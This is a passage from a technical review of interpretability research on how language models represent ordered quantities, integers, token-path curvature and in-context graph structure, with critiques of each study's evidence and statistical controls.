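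Models with a more readable character count did not always predict line breaks better. Pythia 160M had a slightly higher R² than Pythia 410M but predicted far fewer breaks. Gemma 3 4B had an R² of only 0.491 but still predicted at least 63.9% of the breaks, as did every other Gemma 3 model tested.

T-Tech's replication limited every line to 150 characters, so the character count and the number of characters remaining always add up to 150, and the probes cannot show which one the model represents. In the strongest models, the coil completed a turn about every 155 characters, which is close to the line width, but only tests at other widths could show whether the two change together. T-Tech did not test boundary heads or alter activations, so the replication is better evidence that the curve exists in other models than it is for the mechanism that uses it.

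### Other ordered quantities

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. They tested bracket depth, code indentation, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. Table columns and bracket depth came closest to one dimension, with over 90% of the centroids' variance on the first component. The bracket result is weak because, in Gemma 2 2B, the centroids for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction and only depth 0 stands apart. The first component may therefore mainly separate text inside brackets from text outside.

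Indentation needed two or three components. Some of Qwen3 4B's heads greatly changed the distances between indentation levels but kept the levels in order, much as Haiku's boundary heads do. Order of magnitude needed four or five components and showed no clear progression. Bassi and Tomar suggest that simple curves form when a token alone reveals the value. Bracket depth doesn't fit this explanation well, since it depends on earlier brackets.

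Some ordered quantities don't need a curve. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained very small transformers to compare adjacent items in a hidden ranking. When the models also learned to compare distant items, the items' vectors lay nearly along a straight line in the right order. A straight line is enough to decide which of two items ranks higher, whereas deciding where to break text requires distinguishing 41 characters from 42. In the pretrained model Qwen2.5 1.5B, Singh found the digits only roughly in order, with 0 far from the others.

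### A helix for integers

Arithmetic also requires a model to distinguish neighbouring values precisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation at the token for a number a as

h(a) = C·B(a),

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

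The matrix C, found by linear regression, assigns each of the nine terms a direction in activation space. The first term increases steadily along a line, and each cosine–sine pair traces a circle. A line combined with one circle makes an ordinary helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

The circle of period 2 separates odd from even numbers, the circle of period 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle of period 100 tracks the position within a hundred. From 37 to 38, the angle changes by 180° on the circle of period 2, 72° on that of period 5, 36° on that of period 10 and only 3.6° on that of period 100. The numbers 37 and 47 coincide on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, but they are 36° apart on the circle of period 100 and also differ in the linear term. The short-period circles separate neighbouring integers just as ripples separate neighbouring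 character counts.

A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves, showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's activations. The peak at 2 appeared when the researchers analysed 360 numbers but not 361, so patching provides better evidence for that period. They chose a period of 100 partly because its wave was large and partly because people count in base ten.

To test the fit, they ran the model on a different sum, a′ + b, and replaced the activation at a′ with the helix's point for a. They measured how much this raised the score for the correct answer to a + b. They compared the helix with the real activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a nine-term polynomial in a. The table gives the rise for GPT-J at each method's best layer, as a percentage of the rise from the real activation.

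| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, whole part | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix has more than twice the effect of the polynomial, although both have nine terms. Removing the line reduces the helix's effect only slightly, so most of the effect comes from the circles. On division, multiplication and the equation, the principal components do better than the helix, so the activations probably contain structure that the helix misses. Small differences look large for a mod 2 because the real activation raised the score by less than 1 point there, compared with more than 5 on every other task.

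A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, which suggests that the flexibility of the helix's nine terms does not alone explain the result. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still outperformed the principal components on the remaining 20%. Removing the helix's directions from the activations did about as much damage to addition as removing the whole activation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 for the numbers 0 to 99. But adding numbers by their positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself scored over 80%. They argue that the models add by rotating the circles instead.

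The helix covers only a limited range of numbers. GPT-J's activations jump at 100, which suggests that three-digit numbers have a separate arrangement. Models such as Gemma 2 split numbers into single digits, so they must need a further way to combine the digits.

### Number waves in other models

Later studies found the same kind of waves beyond two-digit sums. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the starting vectors for numbers in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. A probe built from sine waves read numbers from activations in ordinary sentences with over 90% accuracy in most cases. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on bare arithmetic, but probes trained on arithmetic did not work on sentences.

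For numbers too long for one token, the activation at the last token also encodes the earlier pieces. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the probe recovered the piece just before the last with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero five pieces back.

Štefánik and colleagues then took multiplication and division problems that models had got wrong and moved the activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The result is evidence that later layers use the pattern, but the method can't improve a model's arithmetic because it needs the correct answer in advance.

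Peaks in a Fourier transform are much weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined and in older word embeddings. The peaks even appear in a tally of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. The team trained several kinds of network on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder, to see when the peaks correspond to usable structure. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at chance even though its peak at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

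Their explanation starts from what a peak measures. Group N numbers by their remainder r on division by T, let μ_r be the average vector of each group, and let μ be the overall average. The total strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers is then

Φ = (N/T) · Σ ‖μ_r − μ‖².

This depends only on how far apart the group averages are. If the members of each group scatter widely in the same directions, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them, however strong the wave is.

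When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one drawn according to the overall frequencies, the transformer's peaks hardly changed, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Shortening the context or limiting how many numbers appeared together also left the peaks in place but lowered the probe's accuracy. The peaks therefore depend only on how often each number appears, while separable groups also depend on the words and other numbers around it.

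## The path a text traces from token to token

The rings, curves and helices described so far are arrangements of concepts. A token path instead follows a single text at one layer, and researchers usually measure how sharply the path turns at each token.

### Measuring a turn

Let xₖ be the activation of the k-th token. The displacement from this token to the next is

vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ,

and the curvature is the angle between two successive displacements:

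cₖ = arccos( vₖ·vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) ).

Suppose three tokens have activations at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The displacements are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so the path turns by 90°. If the third activation is at (3, 0) instead, the displacements are (1, 0) and (2, 0). Their dot product is 2, the same as the product of their lengths, so the cosine is 1 and the angle is 0°. The second step is twice as long as the first, but step length doesn't affect the angle. A path that reverses direction turns by 180°.

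Researchers average these angles over a sentence or passage, and interpreting the average requires a baseline. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a path made of random steps turns by about 90° each time. In a text with no continuity, successive activations would be unrelated points scattered around a common centre, and the path would turn by about 120°. This is because any two such points are about equally far apart, so three in a row form a nearly equilateral triangle. Its inside angles are about 60°, which leaves a turn of about 120° at the middle point.

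### Sentences straighten in the middle layers

Interest in straight paths came from research on vision. Olivier Hénaff and others had proposed that the visual system turns the tangled sequence of images on the retina into a straighter path, which is easier to extrapolate. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, tested the same idea in GPT-2 XL on 8,408 English sentences. The average angle fell by roughly 10° between the first layer and the middle layers, then rose again towards the output for many sentences. The angle did not fall in an untrained copy of the model.

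The fall in curvature was larger in larger models, across five sizes from 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. It also grew with training data, from almost nothing after 1 million words to a plateau at 100 million. Two more results linked curvature to prediction. Sentences made of rarer three-word sequences had somewhat more curved paths in the middle layers. When GPT-2 XL continued a sentence from its first three tokens, its continuation followed a straighter path than the human one. The model always chose the most probable next token, which favours predictable text, so this may be the same effect as with the three-word sequences.

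The paths in the middle layers are only relatively straight. Hosseini and Fedorenko plot average turns per sentence of roughly 100° to 130° for layers 1 and 20, so even in the middle layers a typical step partly reverses the one before. Extending such a path in a straight line would not locate the next activation. Hosseini and Fedorenko also suggest a second explanation, that predicting language benefits from information that changes slowly, which would smooth the path as a side effect. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If each activation were half the previous one plus a fresh random vector, the average turn would be about 104° without any extrapolation.

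### Where more context straightens the path

The 2023 experiments compared layers and models. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, asked whether paths also straighten within a prompt, as the model picks up its pattern. They used the base version of Gemma 2 27B and defined the straightening at layer p as

S = C₀ − Cₚ,

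where C₀ is a sequence's average angle at the first layer and Cₚ its average at layer p. They concentrated on layers 15 to 25.

They began with 600 passages of natural text from LAMBADA, a set of story excerpts whose last word people can guess only from the whole passage. The passages straightened in the middle layers, but much less when the researchers shuffled the tokens. This shows that word order matters, but it doesn't compare short contexts with long ones.

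The grid-walk experiment did vary context length. Each prompt was a random walk on a six-by-six grid of common words, a task known as graph tracing. The researchers inserted new five-word test walks either within the first 64 tokens or near the end of a 1,024-token prompt. With the long context, the model gave grid neighbours higher scores than other words, and the test walks' paths were straighter by 0.75 of a standard deviation. Showing a test walk once near the start of the prompt didn't change its straightness, so copying a remembered sequence doesn't explain the effect. Paths also straightened on a hidden four-by-four grid in which each position could appear as any of four related words, even for pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the prompt.

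The third class consisted of question-and-answer tasks. In the few-shot tasks, the model saw eight solved examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, before a new question. In the riddle tasks, it chose among five answers, with or without seeing eight solved riddles first. The effect of context in this third class depended on which part of the prompt the researchers measured.

| Task | Part of the text | Effect of more context |
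|---|---|---|
| Grid walk | New five-word walk | Straighter |
| Hidden grid | New five-word walk | Straighter |
| Countries and capitals | Question | Less straight after the first example, then steady |
| | Line break and "A:" | Steadily straighter |
| | Answer | No change |
| Riddles | Question | No clear change |
| | List of choices | Straighter |
| | Answer | Less straight |

Straightness therefore tracked success in only one kind of task. On the grid, average straightening correlated with the gap between the scores of neighbours and non-neighbours (r = 0.87), and more strongly with the neighbours' scores alone (r = 0.99). But these correlations come from five context lengths, and any two quantities that grow with context would correlate across them. For the few-shot tasks, Hosseini and colleagues analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly. The result shows that a model can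 learn to answer without straightening the answer's path, but it does not show how right and wrong answers differ. An answer like "Riga" is only a token or two long, and every angle needs three tokens, so the surrounding template affects the answer's score.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models have several strategies for using context, only some of which straighten the path. That seems reasonable, but the grid result may have a simpler cause. On a flat grid, away from the edges, a random walk is equally likely to go straight on, turn left, turn right or go back, so its average turn is 90°. If the same words were scattered at random in a high-dimensional space, the average turn would be 135°, because each move to a new word is a turn of 120° and each return to the previous word is a turn of 180°. So if the words' activations come to be arranged like the grid, the path straightens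 whether or not the model extrapolates along it. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, and they studied one model family.

### Does the model follow the path?

If a model predicted the next token by extending its token path, it should be less certain after a sharp bend. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. They averaged the last three angles before each token and compared the result with the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The two were weakly correlated. The correlation peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, so curvature accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy.

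They also moved single activations in the middle layers by a fifth of the distance to the next token's activation. When they moved an activation in directions the path had recently taken, changes in curvature correlated with changes in entropy. Moving it in random directions, or in the directions along which activations vary most overall, produced no reliable correlation. This is the best causal evidence so far that the recent path matters. It doesn't show that later layers respond to the angle itself, because moving an activation along the path also changes how much it resembles the preceding tokens' activations.

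Training experiments support this, though the effects were small. King and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in two middle layers, which made the models slightly more confident. Models rewarded for curvature became less confident on two of three datasets. All the models predicted held-out text about equally well. Hosseini and Fedorenko had suggested in 2023 that straightening might explain why larger models predict better, but straighter paths did not improve prediction in these experiments, at least at this scale.

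A more direct test gives the extrapolation idea little support. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, fitted a straight line to the activations of three successive words in the middle layer of GPT-2 small, extended it by one step, and measured how far the next word's activation landed from that point. If the idea is right, this distance should be larger for words with higher surprisal, meaning those to which the model gave a lower probability. In ten stories totalling about 10,000 words, the correlation between distance and surprisal was only 0.044, and it was almost the same in two Pythia models. The distance did slightly improve predictions of how long people took to read each word.

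Barenholtz also compared the direction of the fitted line with later steps, ignoring whether a step went forwards or backwards. The cosine similarity was 0.44 for the next step and 0.10 for the one after, against 0.029 for unrelated directions. Barenholtz takes the 0.44 as a sign of very local continuity, but the fitted line and the next step share a point. Unrelated activations would form the same equilateral triangle as before, giving 0.5 for the next step and almost 0 for the one after. The measured values are close to these, so they are weak evidence of any momentum in the middle layer. Barenholtz concludes that the model computes each position afresh from the whole context and does not use the path. These were small models, and the distances covered every dimension at once, so models might still extrapolate within some smaller subspace.

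### The path of one token through the layers

Other studies apply the same formula to the path that a single token's activation takes from layer to layer. Apart from rescaling, each step in this path is the vector that one layer added to the residual stream, so a small angle means that two successive layers added vectors with similar directions. The path from token to token can be straight even when each token's path through the layers is crooked, and vice versa.

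Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, followed one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences through BERT-type models, which read a text in both directions. For comparison, they built 1,000 artificial paths per word, keeping the length of every step but choosing its direction at random. They counted angles below 80° or above 100°. The 12-layer BERT had 45 such angles out of 1,100, the 24-layer version had 633 out of 2,300, and the random paths had practically none.

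This test is easy to pass. In 768 dimensions, angles between random directions have a standard deviation of about 2°, so an angle 10° from perpendicular is nearly five standard deviations out. The test rules out layers adding vectors in uniformly random directions, which few people would have expected. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and this alone would make steps line up more often. Comparing against an untrained model, or against steps taken from other words, would have been a harder test. Even so, about 96% of the angles in the smaller BERT lie within 10° of perpendicular.

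Di Sipio and colleagues interpret the bends as evidence that tokens move through a curved space, as light does in general relativity, though paths can also bend in flat space. They also found that deleting "river" from "They went to the river bank yesterday" changed the path of "bank" more than deleting "yesterday" did. An attention head that attends to relevant context would produce that difference in any geometry.

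Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, used a better control. They averaged the activations of all tokens in a prompt and followed the average through the layers of three models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The path turned by an average of 41° to 48° per layer for multi-step reasoning prompts, compared with 15° to 18° for small variations in wording such as "cat" and "a cat". With random weights, the differences between prompt types shrank to under 3°, so they depend on training, not just the architecture. Shuffling the layers or the category labels removed a separate effect, in which prompts about related things drew closer together.

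These controls leave open which properties of the text the trained models respond to. Reasoning prompts differ from "a cat" in vocabulary and grammar as well as in difficulty, so the results don't justify calling curvature a measure of computational complexity. The caption of a plot about ambiguous words also mentions "mock data", and the plotted values nearly match those given in the text for GPT-2, so the study's numbers need replication before anyone relies on them.

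### What a curvature number can show

Sentence boundaries alone can change both kinds of curvature. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, ran stories through Qwen3 4B and aligned the measurements at sentence ends. The token path was straightest at the last word of a sentence, and that word's path through the layers was also unusually direct. Surprisal, which is high when the model gave the actual word a low probability, peaked at the next word. Here a straight path comes just before a word that is hard to predict, the opposite of what the extrapolation idea suggests. After He and colleagues accounted for grammatical load and changes of meaning, knowing whether a word ended a sentence helped explain curvature far more than it helped explain surprisal.

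Two sets of prompts can therefore differ in average curvature just because one has shorter sentences or a more repetitive template. A comparison is more informative when the measured words stay the same and only the earlier context changes.

Unlike probes, curvature needs no labels, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which concept to look for, so it is an easy way to notice that a model treats two texts differently. But a curvature value doesn't correspond to a particular concept or let researchers predict a particular output. An average turn of 105°, for example, could come from slow-changing context, a repeated template or a grid-like arrangement of words. A point on the weekday ring, by contrast, corresponds to a particular day, and researchers can predict how the answer will change when a patch moves that point.

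## Graph shapes that appear when a prompt walks through a graph

Models learn the order of the weekdays and months during training, before they see the prompt. A prompt can also give words relations that they have nowhere else, for example by announcing a new product called "strawberry". In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations rearrange to match such relations. They used graph tracing, the task in which Hosseini and colleagues later saw token paths straighten.

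### The graph-tracing task

Park and colleagues took 16 common words with no obvious connection and placed them at random on a four-by-four grid. In their main example, "apple" is in the top left corner, with "bird" to its right and "house" below it. The grid has 24 edges, which join each word to the words directly above, below and beside it. The prompt lists the words visited on a random walk, which moves to a random neighbour at each step. It might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Nothing in the prompt mentions a grid. The model must predict the next word, and after "apple" both "bird" and "house" are correct.

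The other two graphs were a ring of ten fruits and vegetables and a honeycomb lattice of 30 words. For the ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours, such as "apple, banana" and "orange, onion", instead of a continuous walk, so the model had to infer the ring from separate links.

The researchers recorded activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens. They ran a batch of prompts, one starting at each word, so that every word appeared at least once. In 50 tokens of a walk on the grid, a word appears about three times on average. These centroids are narrower in scope than the weekday ones, because they describe one layout of the words and only the last part of the prompt. The researchers then used PCA to project the centroids onto two dimensions.

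### How the shape emerges

Park and colleagues plotted the grid words at layer 26 of the model's 32, after 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens. The grid emerged as the context grew. After 1,400 tokens, words that were neighbours in the grid lay next to each other in the plot, and lines drawn between them formed a recognisable four-by-four mesh.

The shape also depends on the layer. In the ring experiment, the early layers reflected the words' ordinary meanings, while the later ones reflected their places in the graph. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, presumably because both are fruits. By about layer 26, they were on nearly opposite sides of the ring, as the prompt's pairs required. The separation was clearer after 400 tokens than after 100.

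The grid was more widely spaced in the middle than around the border. Park and colleagues attribute this to how often the walk visits each word. Over a long walk, a word's visits are proportional to its number of neighbours. Each of the four inner words has four neighbours and makes up about 1 in 12 tokens, while each corner word has two and makes up about 1 in 24.

The basic result is easy to reproduce. Park and colleagues saw similar shapes in four other Llama and Gemma 2 models, the smallest with about a billion parameters. Arditi obtained the same grid in Llama 3.1 8B with centroids averaged over the last 200 tokens (*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). Jack Ransome also recovered the grid, averaging only the last four occurrences of each word (*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, 2026). Ransome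 tried new graphs too, one of which seemed to need three dimensions.

Ransome then compared the planes that contained the grid in different runs. Ten different walks gave similar planes when the words kept the same places on the grid, but the planes were barely aligned when the same words moved to new places. The model therefore has no fixed plane for arranging whatever words the prompt supplies, and a plane found for one layout is of little use for another.

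### Dirichlet energy

A plot that looks like a grid is only an impression, so Park and colleagues also measured how well the centroids fitted the graph. Their measure was the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all edges i–j,

where hᵢ is the centroid of word i. The energy is low when words joined by an edge have similar activations. Park and colleagues' own formula counts each edge once in each direction, which doubles every value but doesn't affect comparisons.

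Suppose four words form a chain a–b–c–d, and their activations have only one dimension. If the words lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, every edge has length 1 and the energy is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If b and c swap places, the edges have lengths 2, 1 and 2, and the energy is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. Both arrangements use the same four points, but the second has higher energy because it puts some linked words farther apart.

The energy can also fall only because the activations bunch together. Halving every distance cuts the energy to a quarter without changing the shape. If all four words share one point, the energy is zero, although the activations then contain no information about the graph.

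Park and colleagues note that the measured energy never reached zero and that the words stayed distinct in the PCA plots. This rules out a complete collapse but not a partial one, so they repeated the measurement after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, both arrangements have a variance of 1.25, so their standardised energies are 2.4 and 7.2. These values stay the same if the points shrink together. The standardised curves looked much like the originals but were noisier, especially for rings.

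Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, dealt with shrinkage by dividing the energy by the total for all pairs of words, whether or not an edge joins them. In the example, this total is 20, so the two arrangements score 0.15 and 0.45. If the grid's 16 words were all equally far apart, they would score 0.2, because edges join 24 of their 120 pairs.

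Energy depends on the positions of distant words only through that total, so Lepori and colleagues added a second measure, the correlation between the distance separating two words' activations and the number of steps between the words on the graph. In the example, the correlation is 1 for the correct order and 0.4 for the swapped one. They tested OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3 on square grids and straight chains of 16 or 25 words. As the prompt grew longer, energy generally fell and the correlation rose, but for some combinations of model and graph the shape formed early and then deteriorated.

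Park and colleagues proved that if the centroids had the lowest energy possible without collapsing, their first two principal components would form a standard drawing of the graph called a spectral embedding. They compared the model's first two components with this drawing on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Both components scored 0.95 for the grid and about 0.75 for the honeycomb, while the ring's scored 0.94 and 0.93.

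The spectral embedding of a four-by-four grid also has a cramped border, with outer gaps about 29% narrower than the middle ones. This embedding depends only on the graph's edges, not on how often a walk visits each word, so visit frequency may explain only part of the distortion. Park and colleagues propose that the model in effect minimises this energy as it reads, which is one of several theories of why the shape forms.

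### Accuracy and the order of events

Park and colleagues scored predictions by what they call rule-following accuracy, the total probability the model gives to valid next words. After "apple", this is the combined probability of "bird" and "house". The measure suits a random walk because more than one next word is valid at each step. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 grid words would score about 0.2. In Arditi's reproduction, Llama 3.1 8B reached about 0.9 after roughly 1,000 tokens.

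On all three graphs, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues saw the same order in their other models. They conclude that a model learns the graph's structure before it can make valid predictions.

The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the predictions depend on the shape. The same earlier computation could produce both, with the shape appearing after less evidence. A graph can look well organised after each edge has come up once or twice, while a confident prediction may need more repetitions.

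### Comparison with memorisation

A model could also do well by remembering which words had followed the current one earlier in the prompt. Each of those words is a neighbour, so copying any of them gives a valid answer. Park and colleagues compared Llama's accuracy with two idealised versions of this strategy. In the first, one-shot memorisation, the model scores 1 if the current word has already appeared and 0 otherwise. If the graph has n words and each of the l tokens in the context is an independent random choice among them, the expected accuracy is

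p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

In two-shot memorisation, the word must have appeared at least twice:

p₂ = p₁ − (l/n)·((n − 1)/n)^(l − 1).

For a ring of 50 words, the formulas give these values:

| Context length | One-shot | Two-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 200 | 98% | 91% |

Llama's accuracy matched neither curve on a 50-word ring or a 25-word grid. It rose slowly with the logarithm of the context length at first, then abruptly began to rise faster. This change came at longer context lengths for larger graphs. On square grids of 25 to 144 words, the context length at which it occurred grew as a power of the grid's size.

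Park and colleagues compare the bend to percolation, in which links appear one by one between isolated points until a large connected cluster suddenly forms. Before such a cluster forms, the prompt contains only fragments of the graph, and the lowest-energy arrangement separates the fragments without showing the structure inside them. Park and colleagues call the analogy loose, because their graphs are small and a proper test would need graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100.

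The comparison rules out two very simple kinds of copying. Both assume perfect recall after a fixed number of sightings, but a real model's recall might improve gradually. Both also treat each word as an independent draw, but a walk on a grid tends to stay in one area for a while and visits corners less often. On honeycomb graphs of 48 to 286 words, Llama was generally less accurate than either formula predicts. Park and colleagues take this as a sign of a different process, but imperfect copying would also produce lower accuracy. Arditi argues that an induction circuit, a known copying mechanism, can account for both the predictions and the shape.

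### Weekdays on a scrambled ring

Unlike the words in the grid, such as "apple" and "sand", the days of the week already have a strong arrangement that could compete with a new one. Park and colleagues placed the seven days in a random order around a new ring and prompted Llama 3.1 8B with random pairs of neighbours from that ring.

At layer 21, the weekdays still formed a ring in calendar order in the first two principal components. Lines drawn between days that were neighbours in the new order crossed this ring and made a star. In the third and fourth components, the same lines formed a second ring, with the days in the new order.

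At first, the model predicted the calendar neighbours of each day. Their probability dropped quickly and then more slowly, while the probability of the new neighbours rose. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order, even though the calendar ring still accounted for more of the variance among the centroids. The components with the most variance therefore don't always affect the output most.

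A second ring could be left over from training rather than a response to the prompt. Modell and colleagues found that weekday loops bend out of their plane, and a regular bend can itself rearrange the days. For example, a wave that goes round twice a week puts them in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Such a ring could appear in the third and fourth components whatever the prompt contained. But Park and colleagues measured the new ring's energy separately in each pair of components and found that the reduction with longer context occurred in the third and fourth, a change that a bend left over from training would not produce.

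In David and Fomin's experiment with a scrambled week, the calendar order also remained at the weekday token, where Park and colleagues took their measurements.

A model's activations can also contain the shapes of two new graphs at once. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a prompt made of 100-token stretches, each from a walk on either a four-by-four grid or a ring. Both graphs used the same 16 words, so a word's neighbours depended on which graph the stretch came from. When the two graphs were mixed evenly and the context was 1,400 tokens long, PCA recovered both shapes, in perpendicular subspaces.

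Principal components are perpendicular by construction, so the right angle between the subspaces is not evidence that the model keeps the graphs apart. It is more informative that both shapes can be recovered at all, though the evidence for this is mainly the plots. In a test of the ring, Kowalyshyn and colleagues report a normalised energy of 0.785 with a short context and 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, although a better fit should have lowered it. The rise is within the uncertainty of ±0.076 and may be noise, but the energy showed no sign of falling. The ring was nevertheless clear in the first two components by then, possibly because energy summed over thousands of dimensions can miss a shape that occupies only two of them.

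### Graphs learned during training

In graph tracing, the model's weights don't change, and the shape exists only in the activations for that prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained transformers from scratch to store a graph in their weights, in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). They also found graph-like arrangements, in the table of starting vectors for the tokens.

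Their main graph was a path-star, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. With paths of three steps, two of the branches might be

root – a₁ – a₂ – a₃ and root – b₁ – b₂ – b₃.

The researchers trained the model on two kinds of examples. In edge examples, the input was a node and the target was an adjacent node. These examples covered every edge in both directions. In path examples, the input was the far end of a path, such as b₃, and the target was the whole path from the root. The path examples covered 75% of the paths, and the researchers tested the model on the rest. The training data included every edge of the test paths but no complete test path.

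The first step after the root is the hard one because the model, given b₃, has to choose b₁ from all the nodes next to the root. After that, each node has only one way forward. A model that stored the graph as a list of edges would have to look up b₂ from b₃ and then b₁ from b₂ before producing its first step. Training rewards only the final result of this chain, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn it should grow exponentially with the length of the path.

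The models learned graphs of up to 50,000 nodes in their weights and chose the first step of unseen paths, some of them ten steps long, with up to 100% accuracy. They did so even when the path examples trained them only on that step. Mamba, a type of network that doesn't use attention, also succeeded. By contrast, models trained to predict one token at a time fail at this task even on tiny graphs when the graph is in the prompt instead of the weights.

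This was possible because the starting vectors for the two ends of a branch, such as b₁ and b₃, were more similar to each other than to those on other branches. The model could therefore find b₁ with a single comparison instead of a chain of lookups. Models whose starting vectors were frozen at random values failed to find paths, which is further evidence that the arrangement matters for this task.

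The arrangement also appeared when the researchers trained models on edges alone, and this is harder to explain. No edge example contains both b₁ and b₃, and simple lookup would have been enough for the task. The two ways of storing the edges correspond to two formulas for how strongly node u predicts node v. If e(u) is the vector for node u, then

lookup: score(u, v) = e(u)ᵀ W e(v), with W = Σ e(x)e(y)ᵀ over all edges x–y,

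geometry: score(u, v) = e(u)·e(v).

In a lookup, the vectors can be arbitrary. If they are perpendicular unit vectors, the score is exactly 1 for an edge and 0 for any other pair, and the matrix W contains all the information about the graph. The geometric version has no such matrix. Neighbours must have similar vectors, so nodes a few steps apart tend to have somewhat similar vectors too.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several reasons why training might favour geometry, and none was sufficient:

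- **Capacity.** The models could store a lookup. On small graphs, models with frozen random starting vectors and one trainable layer memorised all the edges. Geometry also appeared without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that discourage a network from memorising.
- **Speed.** Lookup is easier to find. On small graphs, wide models could form one in two training steps, while geometry took about 100.
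- **Compactness.** Geometry saves little or no space on a path-star or a ring, which have about as many edges as nodes. By the researchers' estimates, a lookup is at most twice as complex and in some cases no more complex at all.

They have a partial theory for networks with only two layers, but why deeper models prefer geometry to lookup remains an open question.

Saving space may still matter for other kinds of data. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that memorised random pairings of subjects and attributes. A lookup needs a number of parameters proportional to the number of facts, but the researchers proved that starting vectors whose length grows only logarithmically are enough. Each subject's vector is a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and the MLP picks out the requested one. When the researchers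 gave the subjects suitable new vectors, the same MLP worked on entirely new pairings without further training, so it had not been storing the facts.

These experiments used artificial facts and models trained from scratch. Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution that ordinary language is much less tidy, and they did not test large pretrained models.

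## Measuring a shape and ruling out artefacts

Most of the shapes described so far first appeared in a plot of two or three principal components. Such a plot can mislead if the points fell into order by chance, if PCA itself produced the curve, or if averaging hid how widely the activations scatter. Each problem needs its own control, because a control for one may not rule out the others.

### How surprising is calendar order?

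If the seven weekday centroids were arranged around a loop in random order, they would fall in calendar order by chance 1 time in 360. Starting from Monday, the other six days can follow in 6! = 720 orders, and half of these are the same loops read in the opposite direction, which leaves 360 distinct orders. For twelve months, there are 11!/2 = 19,958,400.

Those odds apply to a plane chosen in advance. Seven centroids have at most six principal components, which make 15 pairs. An analyst who checks every pair and keeps the best has up to a 15 in 360 chance, about 4%, of finding calendar order by luck. Searching all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B means checking 480 planes, more than the 360 possible orders. The risk is much smaller for the months. Twelve centroids give 55 pairs, or 1,760 planes over 32 layers, but the chance of finding calendar order by luck is still below 1 in 11,000.

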